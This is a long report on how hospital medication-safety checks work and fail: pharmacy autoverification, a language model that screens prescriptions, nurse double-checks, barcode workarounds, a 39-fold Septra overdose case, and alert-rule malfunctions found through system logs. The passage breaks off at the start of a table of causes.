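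With automatic verification, software approves orders that meet a set of rules, and no pharmacist reviews them beforehand. *A 'catch-22' in hospital drug autoverification*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites American Society of Health-System Pharmacists figures showing that 51.6% of US hospitals used it in 2016 and 73.4% in 2023. A hospital counts even if it uses automatic verification only in the emergency department, so the figures don't show what share of orders skip advance review. Shermock and colleagues explain that US inspectors still expect a pharmacist to review nearly every order in advance, and that hospitals must pass inspection to receive federal insurance payments.

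Supporters argue that pharmacists waste time on orders that almost never need changing. The Mayo team tested how well rules could identify those orders. Pharmacists wrote criteria for each of the ten drugs, covering dose, route, frequency, allergies, laboratory values, duplicates and interactions. The rules ran in the background while pharmacists reviewed the same orders as usual, without seeing the results.

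| Verdict of the rules | Approved by pharmacist | Rejected, changed or cancelled | Share not approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without review | 7,388 | 105 | 1.4% |
| Hold for a pharmacist | 5,745 | 166 | 2.8% |
| All orders | 13,133 | 271 | 2.0% |

The rules would have released 56% of the orders. They would have held 166 of the 271 problem orders, a sensitivity of 61%, and let 105 through. (Ojha and colleagues call this 61% "specificity" because they treat a good order as the positive result.) They report that pharmacists had approved 98.6% of the orders that the rules would have released, only slightly more than the 98.0% approved among all orders. Releasing the same number of orders at random would have let through about 151 problem orders instead of 105.

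Most of the 105 were probably harmless. Nearly half involved only a change of schedule, and in 19 cases the pharmacist and the rules both noticed a duplicate but rejected different copies. The team reviewed the charts and found no significant safety concerns. However, the team treated the pharmacist's decision as correct, so the study could not identify errors that the rules caught and a pharmacist missed. Some of the 5,745 approved orders that the rules would have held may have contained such errors. The team had also chosen drugs with fairly simple criteria, so the results provide little evidence about a drug such as warfarin.

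Some hospitals leave far more to software. *Establishment and application of China's first pediatric rational medication intelligent decision system* describes a system that sorts orders into seven levels and sends only one level to pharmacists. They review about 4% of orders and prescriptions, or more than 7,000 a month, and the software releases or blocks the rest. A physician can overturn a block with a pharmacist's approval, but no pharmacist reviews an order that the software wrongly releases.

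*Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* describes another Chinese model, in which software screens the orders, a pharmacist separates the true alerts from the false ones, and a dispensing pharmacist later reviews all orders. This final review can catch errors that the software missed, provided that the dispensing pharmacist does not assume that the two earlier checks were enough.

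Providence Portland Medical Center, an American hospital, has moved back towards human review. Most medication orders in its emergency department used to bypass the pharmacist. In August 2024, the hospital began to require pharmacists to review all orders except those for a few low-risk, urgent drugs. *Impact of restricting medication auto-verification on patient safety in the emergency department* (2026) compares orders for the antibiotic ceftriaxone in the year before the change and the year after, but the results are not yet out. The main measure is the number of reported safety events. Pharmacists may report more problems now that they see nearly every order, so a rise in reports would not necessarily mean that care had become less safe.

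### Systems that rank or flag orders for review

Machine-learning models can also rank orders by risk, so that pharmacists review the riskiest first. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 orders are wrong, and a model places 15 of these among its top 200. A pharmacist who reviews only the top 200 checks a fifth of the orders and could catch 75% of the errors. The other five errors get through unless someone reviews the lower-ranked orders, which staff may skip because the model rated them low risk.

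The model's training data also limit what it can find. King, Abraham and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting self-intercepted medication ordering errors using machine learning*, predicted errors that prescribers had caught themselves, which are convenient for training because the records identify them. But a model trained on errors people noticed may be poor at finding the errors nobody noticed, and pharmacists need the most help with those.

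In the Shanghai study, a language model flagged suspect prescriptions and quoted the relevant part of the drug's package insert. It flagged 77 of the 213 prescriptions, including all 62 that the experts had judged inappropriate. With its help, the two pharmacists caught 61 of the 62, and their average time per prescription fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes. Each pharmacist reviewed half of the prescriptions alone and the other half with the model, so differences between the pharmacists should largely cancel out.

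The pharmacists overrode 11 of the 77 alerts (14%) and were right to override ten of them, but Alruwaili and colleagues put override rates for drug interaction alerts above 90%. The lower rate in Shanghai is not surprising, since four out of five alerts there were correct. Liu and colleagues calculate that if only 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate, instead of 29%, about 35% of the alerts would be correct. Pharmacists might then dismiss many more of them, including some that mattered.

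The pharmacists also made commission errors by accepting five of the 15 false alarms. When the experts looked again, they decided that three of those five alerts were correct, which leaves two of 12 false alarms accepted. The experts knew the study's results by then, so the second figure is less reliable.

The study could not test for omission errors because the model missed none of the 62 bad prescriptions. With the software, the pharmacists marked 66 prescriptions as inappropriate, all of which had alerts that they accepted, and found no problem in the 136 that the software had passed. Without the software, they had wrongly marked nine appropriate prescriptions, so they had been raising some doubts of their own. The software may have correctly reassured them, or they may have stopped looking. Researchers could tell which only by including errors that the model misses. Liu and colleagues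 warn that busy pharmacists may give too little attention to orders without an alert.

### How often a nurse's second check is independent

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check high-risk drugs before a patient receives them. A signature in the record doesn't prove that the second nurse did the check, so the best evidence comes from observers at the bedside. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the medical records to find errors.

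Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses double-checked more than 93% of these, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent. Almost all the others were "primed" in the study's terms, meaning that the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second.

Required double-checks were not clearly linked to fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. The comparison was weak because only 231 doses had a skipped or incomplete check. Only 36 checks were independent, which is too few to judge their effect.

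When the policy let nurses decide whether to double-check, they asked for a second check on 416 of 1,577 doses. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 doses, and the errors that did occur were potentially less serious. A nurse who asks for a check probably has a particular doubt, so the colleague may look more closely. But the study did not assign checks at random, and nurses who ask for them may also be more careful in general.

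Other research is just as divided. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that found three good-quality studies, only one of which linked double-checking with fewer errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 drugs with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The researchers who made that comparison doubted that so small a difference mattered. In the children's hospital, each double-check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If the checks in the older study had taken as long, preventing one error would have required about 124 hours of double-checking.

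More favourable evidence comes from a hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*. Errors were less likely to be harmful when staff had double-checked the drug or when the hospital used electronic prescribing and dispensing. The audit compared errors only with one another, so it cannot show whether double-checking made them rarer.

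One common proposal is to double-check only the most dangerous drugs. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey of 89 units, those that limited double-checks during preparation to high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year, compared with units that checked every drug. Differences in patients or in willingness to report errors are more likely explanations than the double-checking itself. If double-checking were the cause, units with no double-check should have done worst, but they did not differ clearly from those that checked everything.

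Nurses skip or rush these checks for practical reasons that don't depend on decision support. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no colleague available hindered the checks. Some nurses deliberately skipped a check when they thought the risk was low, and junior nurses could be reluctant to question a senior's work. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians, participants performed a median of one of the seven steps of a double-check.

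### Barcode scanners and the ways round them

Barcode scanning adds an automatic check at the point where human checks catch the fewest errors. Nurses are still supposed to compare the drug's label with the electronic record themselves before they scan the drug and the patient's wristband.

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) examined how nurses used barcode scanners at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. The researchers watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, attended meetings and analysed the systems' logs. They identified 15 kinds of workaround, meaning ways to do the job that break the intended procedure. Some nurses put copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, carts or their own belts and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Others scanned one tablet twice instead of scanning two tablets, or carried drugs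 for several patients at once.

The team traced the workarounds to 31 probable causes, many of them mundane. Wristbands got wet or chewed, batteries ran out, and on some packages the barcode was covered by a sticker reminding staff to scan it. Some carts were too big to fit through the door to a patient's room, and if the cart stayed in the corridor, the nurse at the bedside could not see a warning that the drug was for another patient.

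Logs from four of the hospitals show that in December 2005 nurses went ahead without a confirming scan for 10.3% of drugs and 4.2% of patient identifications. For about three quarters of the drug overrides, they reported only that the scan had failed. The stated reason suggested that the nurse thought scanning unnecessary in just four overrides that month. Nurses chose these reasons themselves, and someone in a hurry can also report a failed scan. But the figures suggest that unreliable equipment was a much more common problem than indifference to safety.

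These logs also don't show the most worrying workaround, in which a nurse scans a copy of a patient's wristband at the nursing station. The record looks correct, with no alert or override, although nobody has confirmed who received the drug. If a hospital presses its nurses to reduce overrides, its override rate could therefore improve while nurses make fewer bedside checks.

The scanners did stop errors. Over a later year at the same four hospitals, 23,828 mismatch warnings apparently led nurses to change the drug or the patient. That is about 2,000 a month, compared with nearly 38,000 overrides in the month studied. Koppel and colleagues did not count the errors that reached patients, so their study cannot show whether scanning made care safer overall. The equipment problems have also persisted. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* still lists missing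 barcodes, poor network connections and interruptions among the obstacles.

### Fewer checks or less careful ones

Software can weaken safety by leading staff to make fewer checks or to make the same number with less attention, and these problems need different remedies. The evidence for fewer checks is stronger, largely because many hospitals removed them on purpose. Under automatic verification, pharmacists do not review released orders in advance, which can be established without measuring their vigilance.

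Checks can also disappear by accident. In the barcode study, some physicians had no training or login for the system that recorded which drugs a patient had received. They did not routinely look at those records, so they could fail to stop a drug that the patient no longer needed. This happened because the hospital had moved the information where they could not easily reach it, not because they trusted the software too much. A login would have helped more than a warning about overreliance.

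Evidence that staff check less carefully is weaker. Koppel and colleagues list a "false sense of security" among the causes of workarounds. Some nurses skipped the visual check of the label or wristband because they expected the scanner to catch any mistake. A second nurse also sometimes confirmed a high-risk drug without looking at it. The study doesn't report how often either happened, and it began after the scanners were in use, so it cannot show how many nurses had looked carefully before.

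The other measurements have similar gaps. Mayo's pharmacists already worked with alerts, and the study has no earlier period to show whether they once spent longer than ten seconds on an order. In the children's hospital, observers compared doses with and without a double-check, not wards before and after new software. The Shanghai study compared the same prescriptions with and without software, but it tested only two pharmacists, and their decisions could not affect a patient.

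*The impact of electronic prescribing systems on healthcare professionals’ working practices* reviews several before-and-after studies that measured staff time. In one, the length of nurses' medication rounds did not change significantly, but their documentation time doubled. In another, doctors and nurses said that giving drugs still took longer six months after the change, partly because two people now had to sign for each dose. The second signature is nominally an extra check, but a study of time cannot show whether the second person looked at the drug.

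There is a good case that hospitals had little to lose. If only 1% of required double-checks are independent, software cannot take away much independence, and a primed check that takes 6.4 minutes is a poor use of two nurses. Similarly, if a pharmacist who catches 55% of bad prescriptions, as the juniors in Shanghai did, stops looking at anything without an alert but acts on every correct one, fewer errors get through as long as the software catches more than 55%. In the test, the language model caught all 62 bad prescriptions.

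This argument is convincing for the errors in that test, but it depends on how well both the software and the pharmacist catch each kind of error. The 213 prescriptions contained no clinically significant drug interactions, so the result does not show that the model would find one. There is some reason to doubt it would, since eight of the ten false statements it still made when given the package inserts concerned interactions. The model also had no access to allergies, kidney function or earlier prescriptions. A pharmacist who stopped checking those because the software had passed the order would remove the only check on them.

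Supporters also say that software gives staff time for better checks. Automating easy orders may save only a modest amount of time. At the median of ten seconds each, the 7,493 orders that Mayo's rules would have released represent about 21 hours of work over five days, spread across hospitals in several states. The true total is higher because some orders took much longer than the median, but it is unlikely to change the pharmacists' jobs much. Automating harder orders would save more time but would also remove checks that are more valuable. The developers of the Chinese paediatric system say that its pharmacists can now concentrate on problematic orders. However, saved time can also go to work other than checking, such as nurses' documentation, which doubled.

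Hospitals can also have pharmacists check orders first and use software to look for mistakes afterwards. *Pharmacotherapy Alerting System Reduces Order-Verification Errors* (2013), from the US patient-safety organisation ECRI, describes a 900-bed hospital where software examined orders that pharmacists had already verified, and the pharmacists received feedback soon after each alert. ECRI says this can make verification more accurate. Pharmacists review each order without seeing the software's result, then learn what they missed. They could still become less careful if they expect the software to catch their mistakes, but the hospital would have a record of how many mistakes the software caught and could see whether that number was rising.

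## Incident reports: how an error passes through several checks

When staff discover that a patient has received the wrong drug or dose, they may file an incident report. In serious cases, investigators then interview the people involved to work out what each of them saw. The measurements at Mayo Clinic and in Shanghai covered many orders but only one check at a time. Investigators follow one order through all its checks, so they can find out whether the people who approved it were relying on one another.

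Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gives one of the most detailed public accounts. His book *The Digital Doctor* centers on an overdose at his own hospital, as he explains in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015).

### A 39-fold overdose in San Francisco

In July 2013, a 16-year-old whom Wachter calls Pablo Garcia came to UCSF's children's hospital for a colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disease that causes repeated infections, and he took one tablet of Septra twice a day to prevent them. Septra is a brand of trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the invented warfarin example. That evening he swallowed 38½ tablets. The blog Isegoria reprints the parts of Wachter's book that explain how the order went wrong.

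Jenny Lucca, the resident (a physician in training) who admitted Pablo, wanted him to have his usual tablet. Hospital policy required weight-based doses for children under 40 kg, and Pablo weighed 38.6 kg, so she ordered 5 mg per kilogram. The software calculated 193 mg, but the tablet contains 160 mg, 17% less. Benjamin Chan, the pharmacist who had to approve every medication order for the children's service, noticed the difference. Under another policy, he could not approve a dose that differed from the tablet size by more than 5%, so he texted Lucca to ask her to reorder 160 mg.

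Lucca reopened the ordering screen, typed "160" and clicked to accept. The hospital had made milligrams per kilogram the default unit for children under 40 kg, so the software multiplied 160 by Pablo's weight and arrived at about 6,200 mg, or 38½ tablets. A pharmacist had just told Lucca that 160 was correct, so she had little reason to think about the unit. A default unit counts as decision support only in Karsh's broad sense. The hospital could have left the unit blank and made physicians choose it every time, but Wachter notes that the extra clicks are why few systems do this.

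The software detected the overdose and warned that the dose was much too high. Lucca overrode the warning, probably because most of her earlier alerts had been unnecessary, according to ALiEM's *Book Club Digital Doctor*, a summary on a medical education site. In *The Doctor*, a chapter of *The Digital Doctor*, Wachter writes that even giving a feverish child Tylenol (paracetamol) every four hours triggered an alert. The system also could not distinguish a grave error from a trivial one, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), a report on a talk by Wachter.

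Chan then received the new order and also went ahead despite an alert. Wachter, quoted by a reader in the MetaFilter forum discussion *The Overdose* (2015), reports that pharmacists at the hospital saw alerts on nearly half of roughly 350,000 medication orders a month, or more than 5,000 orders a day. Physicians received 17,000 alerts a month, or about one for every 20 orders.

The number of alerts is probably only part of the explanation. Chan was looking at the reply to his own message, and it contained the number he had asked for. Like the second pharmacist in David U's interferon case, he may have seen what he expected to see. Chan had already found a problem with the Septra order and told Lucca how to fix it, so his second check was not independent of his first.

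The order went next to a packaging robot, which the hospital had installed in 2010 for $7 million. The robot sealed the tablets in barcoded packages and bound them on about six plastic rings for delivery to the ward. Technicians only sorted its output by location. In a passage that the writer Nicholas Carr quotes on his blog, Rough Type, Chan told Wachter that the hospital had stopped having a pharmacist check the robot's work. The reasoning, he said, was that "you're paying so much money because it's so accurate". The robot did pack exactly what the order specified, but a pharmacist looking for packing mistakes would also have seen the very large quantity of a common antibiotic.

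Carr argues that a pharmacist or technician would almost certainly have noticed the problem. In *The Robot*, another chapter of The Digital Doctor, Wachter describes a technician in the hospital's small seventh-floor pharmacy who still read each label and gathered the drugs by hand. She would very likely have wondered why she was tearing 38 tablets from their packs for one dose.

However, people sometimes overlook a strange quantity. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes a nurse who misread an order for 800 mg of phenytoin, a seizure drug, as 8,000 mg. The nurse took 32 vials from three dispensing machines and gave the patient a fatal dose. Colleagues who came to resuscitate the patient had not misread the order, and they noticed the dozens of vials when they first saw them. A technician in San Francisco would have been in the colleagues' position, so the case supports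 Carr's argument more than it weakens it.

Pablo's nurse, Brooke Levitt, had joined the hospital about ten months earlier, straight from nursing school. She was covering a shift on an unfamiliar ward, according to Salber's review of the book, *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (2015). The dose seemed large to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she then scanned the first tablet and the screen confirmed the full dose. She wondered whether Pablo was part of a research programme. Salber adds that Pablo's mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure.

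By then a physician had signed the order, a pharmacist had approved it, and a barcode scanner had matched the sealed packages to it. The match did not show that the dose was safe, because the robot had filled the packages from the same order and they would have matched at any dose.

During the night Pablo complained of numbness and tingling. About six hours after the dose, the chief resident examined him and noticed how much Septra he had taken. Staff at the city's poison control center had never heard of an accidental antibiotic overdose this large. Pablo had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

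Levitt trusted the software too much and showed automation bias when she let a barcode match settle a doubt that she might otherwise have taken to a colleague. Lucca and Chan trusted it too little and dismissed a correct warning, probably because of alert fatigue. Training staff to be more sceptical of computers might have helped Levitt, but it could have made Lucca and Chan even more likely to dismiss the alert.

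One reader on MetaFilter, who had worked in hospital pharmacy before and after computers arrived, blamed the nurse. The reader wrote that nurses used to learn a firm rule never to give ten times the usual dose or more without questioning it. That rule would have stopped this dose, and it does not depend on the software. But Levitt already doubted the dose, as the rule is meant to make a nurse do. She needed someone who was free to answer her question, or a ward where a new nurse felt able to interrupt.

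Wachter explains the case with a model by the psychologist James Reason, which compares each safeguard to a slice of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. In an excerpt on Longreads, Wachter writes that shrinking the holes or adding slices generally works better than trying to eliminate human error. That advice holds only if the slices are independent. Four independent checks that each miss 20% of bad orders would let through 0.16% of them. If two of the four are machines that compare a package with the order, they miss every error in the order, so the other two checks let 4% through, and adding a third such machine would not reduce that figure.

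### Other errors that survived a warning

*10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), a case from CRICO, the insurer of Harvard's hospitals, describes a fatal tenfold overdose that followed a similar path. A patient's list of home medicines gave her dose of digoxin, a heart drug, as 0.0625 without a unit, and nobody checked the entry when reconciling her medicines. By the time she reached a rehabilitation facility, the order was for 0.625 mg. The ordering system there did not accept milligrams, so the admitting resident converted the order correctly to 625 micrograms but did not check the dose itself.

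The facility's pharmacist received a warning that the dose exceeded the daily maximum and overrode it without calling the physician, although hospital policy required a call. A nurse then copied the dose onto the medication record and documented giving it. In the San Francisco case, the pharmacist did call for a correction, over a 17% difference, but then approved a 39-fold overdose. A policy requiring a call therefore protects patients only if pharmacists follow it, and it can introduce a new error when the physician re-enters the order.

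At DeKalb Medical in the United States, a physician ordered 100 mg of amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug usually given in doses of 5 or 10 mg. The physician had repeated another physician's mistake from the patient's file. The pharmacist missed the error despite an alert, and the patient died, according to PSQH's *Case study*. The pharmacy director told federal inspectors that pharmacists may override a warning by mistake because they get so many false alarms. This explanation is plausible, but the director was answering for the department after a death and blamed the software.

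Sometimes a clinician sees two sources disagree and chooses the wrong one. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes an incident in which a patient needed Dilantin, a brand of phenytoin, but a member of the pharmacy staff accepted diltiazem, a heart drug with a similar-looking name, in the ordering system. The nurse noticed that the drug cabinet's display did not match a handwritten entry on the medication record, but trusted the display. Unlike Levitt, this nurse had the correct answer on paper and could have caught the error by asking why the two differed.

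Safety organisations publish errors that got past several people because those are instructive, which is partly why these cases resemble one another. When a pharmacist heeds a warning about digoxin and calls the physician, the patient gets the right dose and there is no death to investigate. The cases show that clinicians can override a correct warning with fatal results, but not how often pharmacists override correct warnings.

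### When another system supplies the wrong data

In the San Francisco, rehabilitation facility and DeKalb cases, the software gave a correct warning. *Unintended adverse consequences of a clinical decision support system* (Stone, 2017) describes two cases in which the decision support itself had harmful effects. Both involved external systems that fed data into the software. Stone discusses poor categorization of data as one of the factors.

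A hypothetical example shows why such an error is hard to notice. A laboratory's system sends a potassium result from a urine sample, but the hospital's software files it as a blood result. Potassium is normally much higher in urine, so the software warns that the patient has a dangerously high level. A physician who treats the patient based on this warning makes a commission error. If the software instead files a dangerous blood result as urine, no alert appears, and a physician who relies on alerts makes an omission error.

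The physician could catch the false warning by opening the laboratory's original report, or by asking why the potassium had been normal that morning. A nurse who knows the patient is well might also question the warning. The missing warning is harder to catch because nothing prompts anyone to look.

Technical staff also have trouble finding the fault, because laboratory staff see a correct result in their own system and the people who maintain the alerts see a rule that works as written. Someone has to follow a result from one system into the other, and a hospital may not have given anyone that job. Two cases cannot show how common such faults are. System logs are a better way than incident reports to find rules that fail without anyone noticing.

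### Patterns in 2,522 reports

In *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, Amato, Salazar and colleagues (2017) examined 2,522 reports of medication errors at the ordering stage, drawn from six sites in a project sponsored by the US Food and Drug Administration. Two pharmacists independently reviewed each report and judged whether computerized order entry had contributed to the error.

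They linked 1,308 of the reports (51.9%) to order entry. The team counted an error as related if the system had actively contributed to it or if a better system might have prevented it, so the figure can include errors that the software did not cause.

| Judgment | Reports | Share of all 2,522 |
|---|---|---|
| The system contributed to the error | 171 | 6.8% |
| The system did not cause the error, but a better one might have prevented it | 1,137 | 45.1% |
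| Not related to order entry | 1,214 | 48.1% |

The San Francisco overdose would belong among the 171, because the default unit helped to cause it. The much larger group of 1,137 depends on the reviewers' judgment of what an optimal system could do. A real system would have to catch a wrong dose without also warning about many correct ones, and clinicians might still override the warning, as Lucca and Chan did. The figure of 1,137 is therefore closer to an upper limit on what better software could have prevented in these reports than to a forecast.

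The most frequent effects on patients were a delay in getting a drug, the possibility of receiving duplicate drugs, and a dose higher than the patient needed. In the ordering system itself, the most common problems included orders that never reached the right place, wrong doses and duplicate orders. Koppel's team had found the first of these problems a decade earlier, with the drug to prevent organ rejection. Reports from several sites describe the same problem, so it was not limited to one old system.

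A misrouted order can escape the later checks because the pharmacist never receives it and the nurse may not know that the patient should have received anything. With a wrong dose, such as 38½ tablets, the pharmacist at least sees the order and can question it. An extra alert about doses would not help with a misrouted order, but a list of orders that nobody has acted on might.

Amato and colleagues could assign a cause in only 403 of the 1,308 related cases (31%), because the reports varied in format, categories and quality. A report may record that a patient received a double dose without recording which screen the physician used, whether an alert appeared or what the pharmacist thought. Wachter obtained such details by interviewing the people involved. A hospital that wants to learn why its checks fail would need to ask staff for these details soon after the error, while they still remember.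 The analysis by Amato and colleagues also covered only ordering errors, so it provides little evidence about mistakes that begin when a pharmacist dispenses a drug or a nurse gives it.

### Errors that leave no report

Most incident reporting depends on staff noticing an error and taking the time to describe it. Pablo's overdose was discovered because he became seriously ill and a physician looked for the reason. If he had taken two tablets instead of one, he might have had no symptoms, and perhaps nobody would have looked. Errors with dramatic or visible effects are therefore more likely to be reported.

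Incident reports are likely to undercount omission errors with any software, but this is a particular problem for tools that use a learned model. Suppose that a sepsis model gives a patient a risk of 8%, below the hospital's alert threshold of 12%. The patient develops sepsis, and the nurse reports a late diagnosis. She never saw a score, so her report may not mention the model. To connect the late diagnosis to the model, an investigator would have to retrieve the score from the system's records and know the threshold that day. If the tool used a written rule, the investigator could at least read it and see why it did not apply.

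Hindsight distorts the cases that people do report. Once investigators know that a patient nearly died, 38½ tablets looks like an obvious mistake. The chief resident saw the mistake at once, but he was looking for the cause of strange symptoms, while Levitt was giving the evening medicines to a patient who seemed well. Her view changed too. According to GBH, she told Wachter that she had thought "what a good kid he is to take all of these pills", then stopped and began to cry.

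Memory is also unreliable after a decision that involved a computer. In a flight-simulator study that Wachter describes in the excerpts on Isegoria, the psychologist Kathleen Mosier showed experienced airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire. All 21 who saw it shut down the engine, which was working normally. In interviews afterwards, two thirds described at least one other sign of fire, although there had been none. A nurse or pharmacist may likewise remember more reasons for trusting an order than there were at the time. Wachter's account relies heavily on interviews, and the ordering records are better evidence of what appeared on the screens than of what people were thinking.

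Details also change as others retell a case. Wachter writes that the unit defaulted to milligrams per kilogram because Pablo weighed less than 40 kg. Salber writes that the system defaulted to whichever unit the physician had used last. Either default would have produced the overdose, but the remedies differ. Resetting the unit whenever a physician reopened an order could have fixed the problem Salber describes, but in Wachter's account it would have restored the same dangerous default.

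Even a perfect reconstruction of an incident doesn't show how many orders went through the same steps safely. UCSF handled about 350,000 medication orders a month, and its physicians and pharmacists must have reordered many children's drugs without harm. The Isegoria blog similarly objects to the search for a "root cause", arguing that a failure has no more of a single cause than a success does. The default unit, the frequent alerts and the robot were there on ordinary days too. For the same reason, nobody can convert the 51.9% that Amato and colleagues found, which is a share of reports, into a risk per order.

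Finally, incident reports seldom record the errors that software prevents. If Lucca had stopped at the warning and corrected the unit, the software would have prevented a 39-fold overdose, and probably nobody would have filed a report. Wachter, who has studied this failure more closely than most people, told UCSF that "we are far safer with computers than without them". He works for the hospital, but he had just published a book about its worst mistake, so he had no obvious wish to protect its software. National figures are compatible with his view. PSQH cites a study in which the rate of drug injuries that began during a hospital stay fell by 23.8% in the United States between 2010 and 2014. Hospitals were installing electronic records quickly in those years, with about $30 billion in federal support, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016).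 Many other things changed at the same time, so the figures do not prove that the software caused the fall.

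## System logs and audits: how outdated or broken content goes unnoticed

Staff rarely report a warning that never appeared, but the software's logs show how often each alert fires. Researchers can look for an alert that began to fire much more or less often, then audit the rule behind it to find out why.

An alert can be wrong because a guideline has changed and the rule behind the alert still gives the old advice. It can also be wrong because the rule no longer matches the hospital's data, even though its medical content is still correct. For example, the hospital may have given a drug a new code while the rule still checks for the old one. A rule with outdated advice runs exactly as before, so its log usually looks normal. A rule that checks for the wrong code fires too often or too rarely, and this can show up in the log.

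### A thyroid reminder that faded over three years

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, commonly makes the thyroid gland underactive, so Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston wanted patients who took it to have a thyroid blood test every year. The hospital's outpatient record system, which it had built itself, displayed a reminder if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In February 2013, Adam Wright, a researcher at the hospital, used this reminder as an example while demonstrating the system, but it did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it.

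Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced the fault to November 2009, when the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody had updated the rule, which still checked for the old code. Staff corrected the rule the day after the demonstration.

The reminder stopped gradually. Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept code 40 in their records and continued to trigger it. Those who started the drug after the change had code 7099, which the rule ignored, but they would not have triggered a reminder in their first year anyway, so the fault had no visible effect for a year. After that, reminders became rarer as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them. Clinicians still saw the reminder for some patients, so it seemed to be working.

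To estimate how many reminders were missing, the team had to work out how many a correct rule would have produced. They took the daily counts from before and after the fault and fitted a linear model to them. It allowed for the date, because alerts tend to increase over the years, and for weekends, when far fewer alerts fire. In simplified form:

expected reminders on day *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *w*

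Here *w* is 1 at the weekend and 0 on a weekday, and the model estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from the days when the rule worked. The expected total over the faulty period was 33,293 reminders. The log contained 23,519, so 9,774 were missed, or 29% of those expected.

The estimate counts missed reminders, and one patient can account for several of them. The model also assumes that the number of patients due for a test followed a steady trend. If physicians had prescribed less amiodarone in those years, the model would have counted the resulting drop in reminders as missed ones. But the number of reminders jumped as soon as staff corrected the rule, which is strong evidence that the fault was real, even if the estimate is rough. The logs don't show how many patients went without a thyroid test, since some clinicians will have ordered it without a reminder.

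### Three more faults at the same hospital

After this chance discovery, the team drew graphs of all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. One alert reminded clinicians to order a blood lead test for two-year-olds, because Massachusetts law requires regular testing. It almost stopped in 2009, then stopped completely, and suddenly returned in 2011. The reminders for children aged one, three and four continued as usual.

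The cause was hard to find. Staff were supposed to record every change to a rule, but their notes showed no change to this one since 2006. An automatic audit log showed that someone had edited the rule, but a software fault made it impossible to reconstruct the order of the changes. The team finally restored old backup tapes and found that someone had added conditions for the patient's sex and smoking status without specifying a value for either. The software treated the empty conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. The analyst may have meant to edit a different rule. Someone later removed the conditions, again without recording the change.

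The other two faults produced too many alerts. In the first, programmers tidied the code that processed reminders during an upgrade, without intending to change how the reminders worked. Reminders for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol screening then appeared in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy. In the second, a rule suggested aspirin or a similar antiplatelet drug for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. The rule relied on an external service to recognise these drugs. After a server restarted, a database fault stopped the service from recognising any drug as an antiplatelet, so the rule recommended one even for patients already taking aspirin.

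| Alert | Duration of the fault | Estimated effect | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test with amiodarone | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 missed | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | 850 days | 176,708 missed | Graphs of old logs |
| All reminders after the upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra | Immediate complaints from users |
| Antiplatelet drugs | 19 days | 69,592 extra | Almost immediate complaints from users |

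On average, about 208 lead reminders were missed each day. Far fewer children than reminders were affected, because a child's reminder came up again whenever a new user opened the chart.

### Surveys and case collections from other hospitals

Wright and colleagues found only two published reports of similar faults, both more than 20 years old. To see whether other hospitals had them, they surveyed chief medical information officers, the physicians in charge of a hospital's clinical software, through a mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Eighteen linked malfunctions to an upgrade of the record system, and 18 linked them to changes in codes or data fields. Users had alerted 24 of the officers to faults, while only six officers had found any by reviewing reports on how the alerts performed. None was totally confident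 of catching every malfunction before it reached users.

The officers chose whether to answer, and those who had experienced malfunctions were probably more likely to do so. The survey also did not ask which record systems they used, and two of the answer options about frequency overlapped ("4 or more times a year" and "1–6 times a year"). On the other hand, officers could only report faults that someone had discovered. Wright and colleagues called the survey preliminary and its sample unrepresentative. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022), a legal analysis from Australia, nonetheless cites the 93% who had experienced a malfunction as confirming how frequent such errors are. The answers of 29 volunteers can't establish that, but they do suggest that the faults were not limited to Boston's in-house software, because 49 of the 50 most recent contributors to the mailing list worked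 at organisations with commercial systems.

In 2018, Wright, Ai and colleagues published a larger collection of cases in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*. They interviewed people at five US health care organisations, asked for examples through an online form, and searched alert logs and users' comments for unreported faults. They had enough detail to classify 68 cases from 14 sites.

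| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
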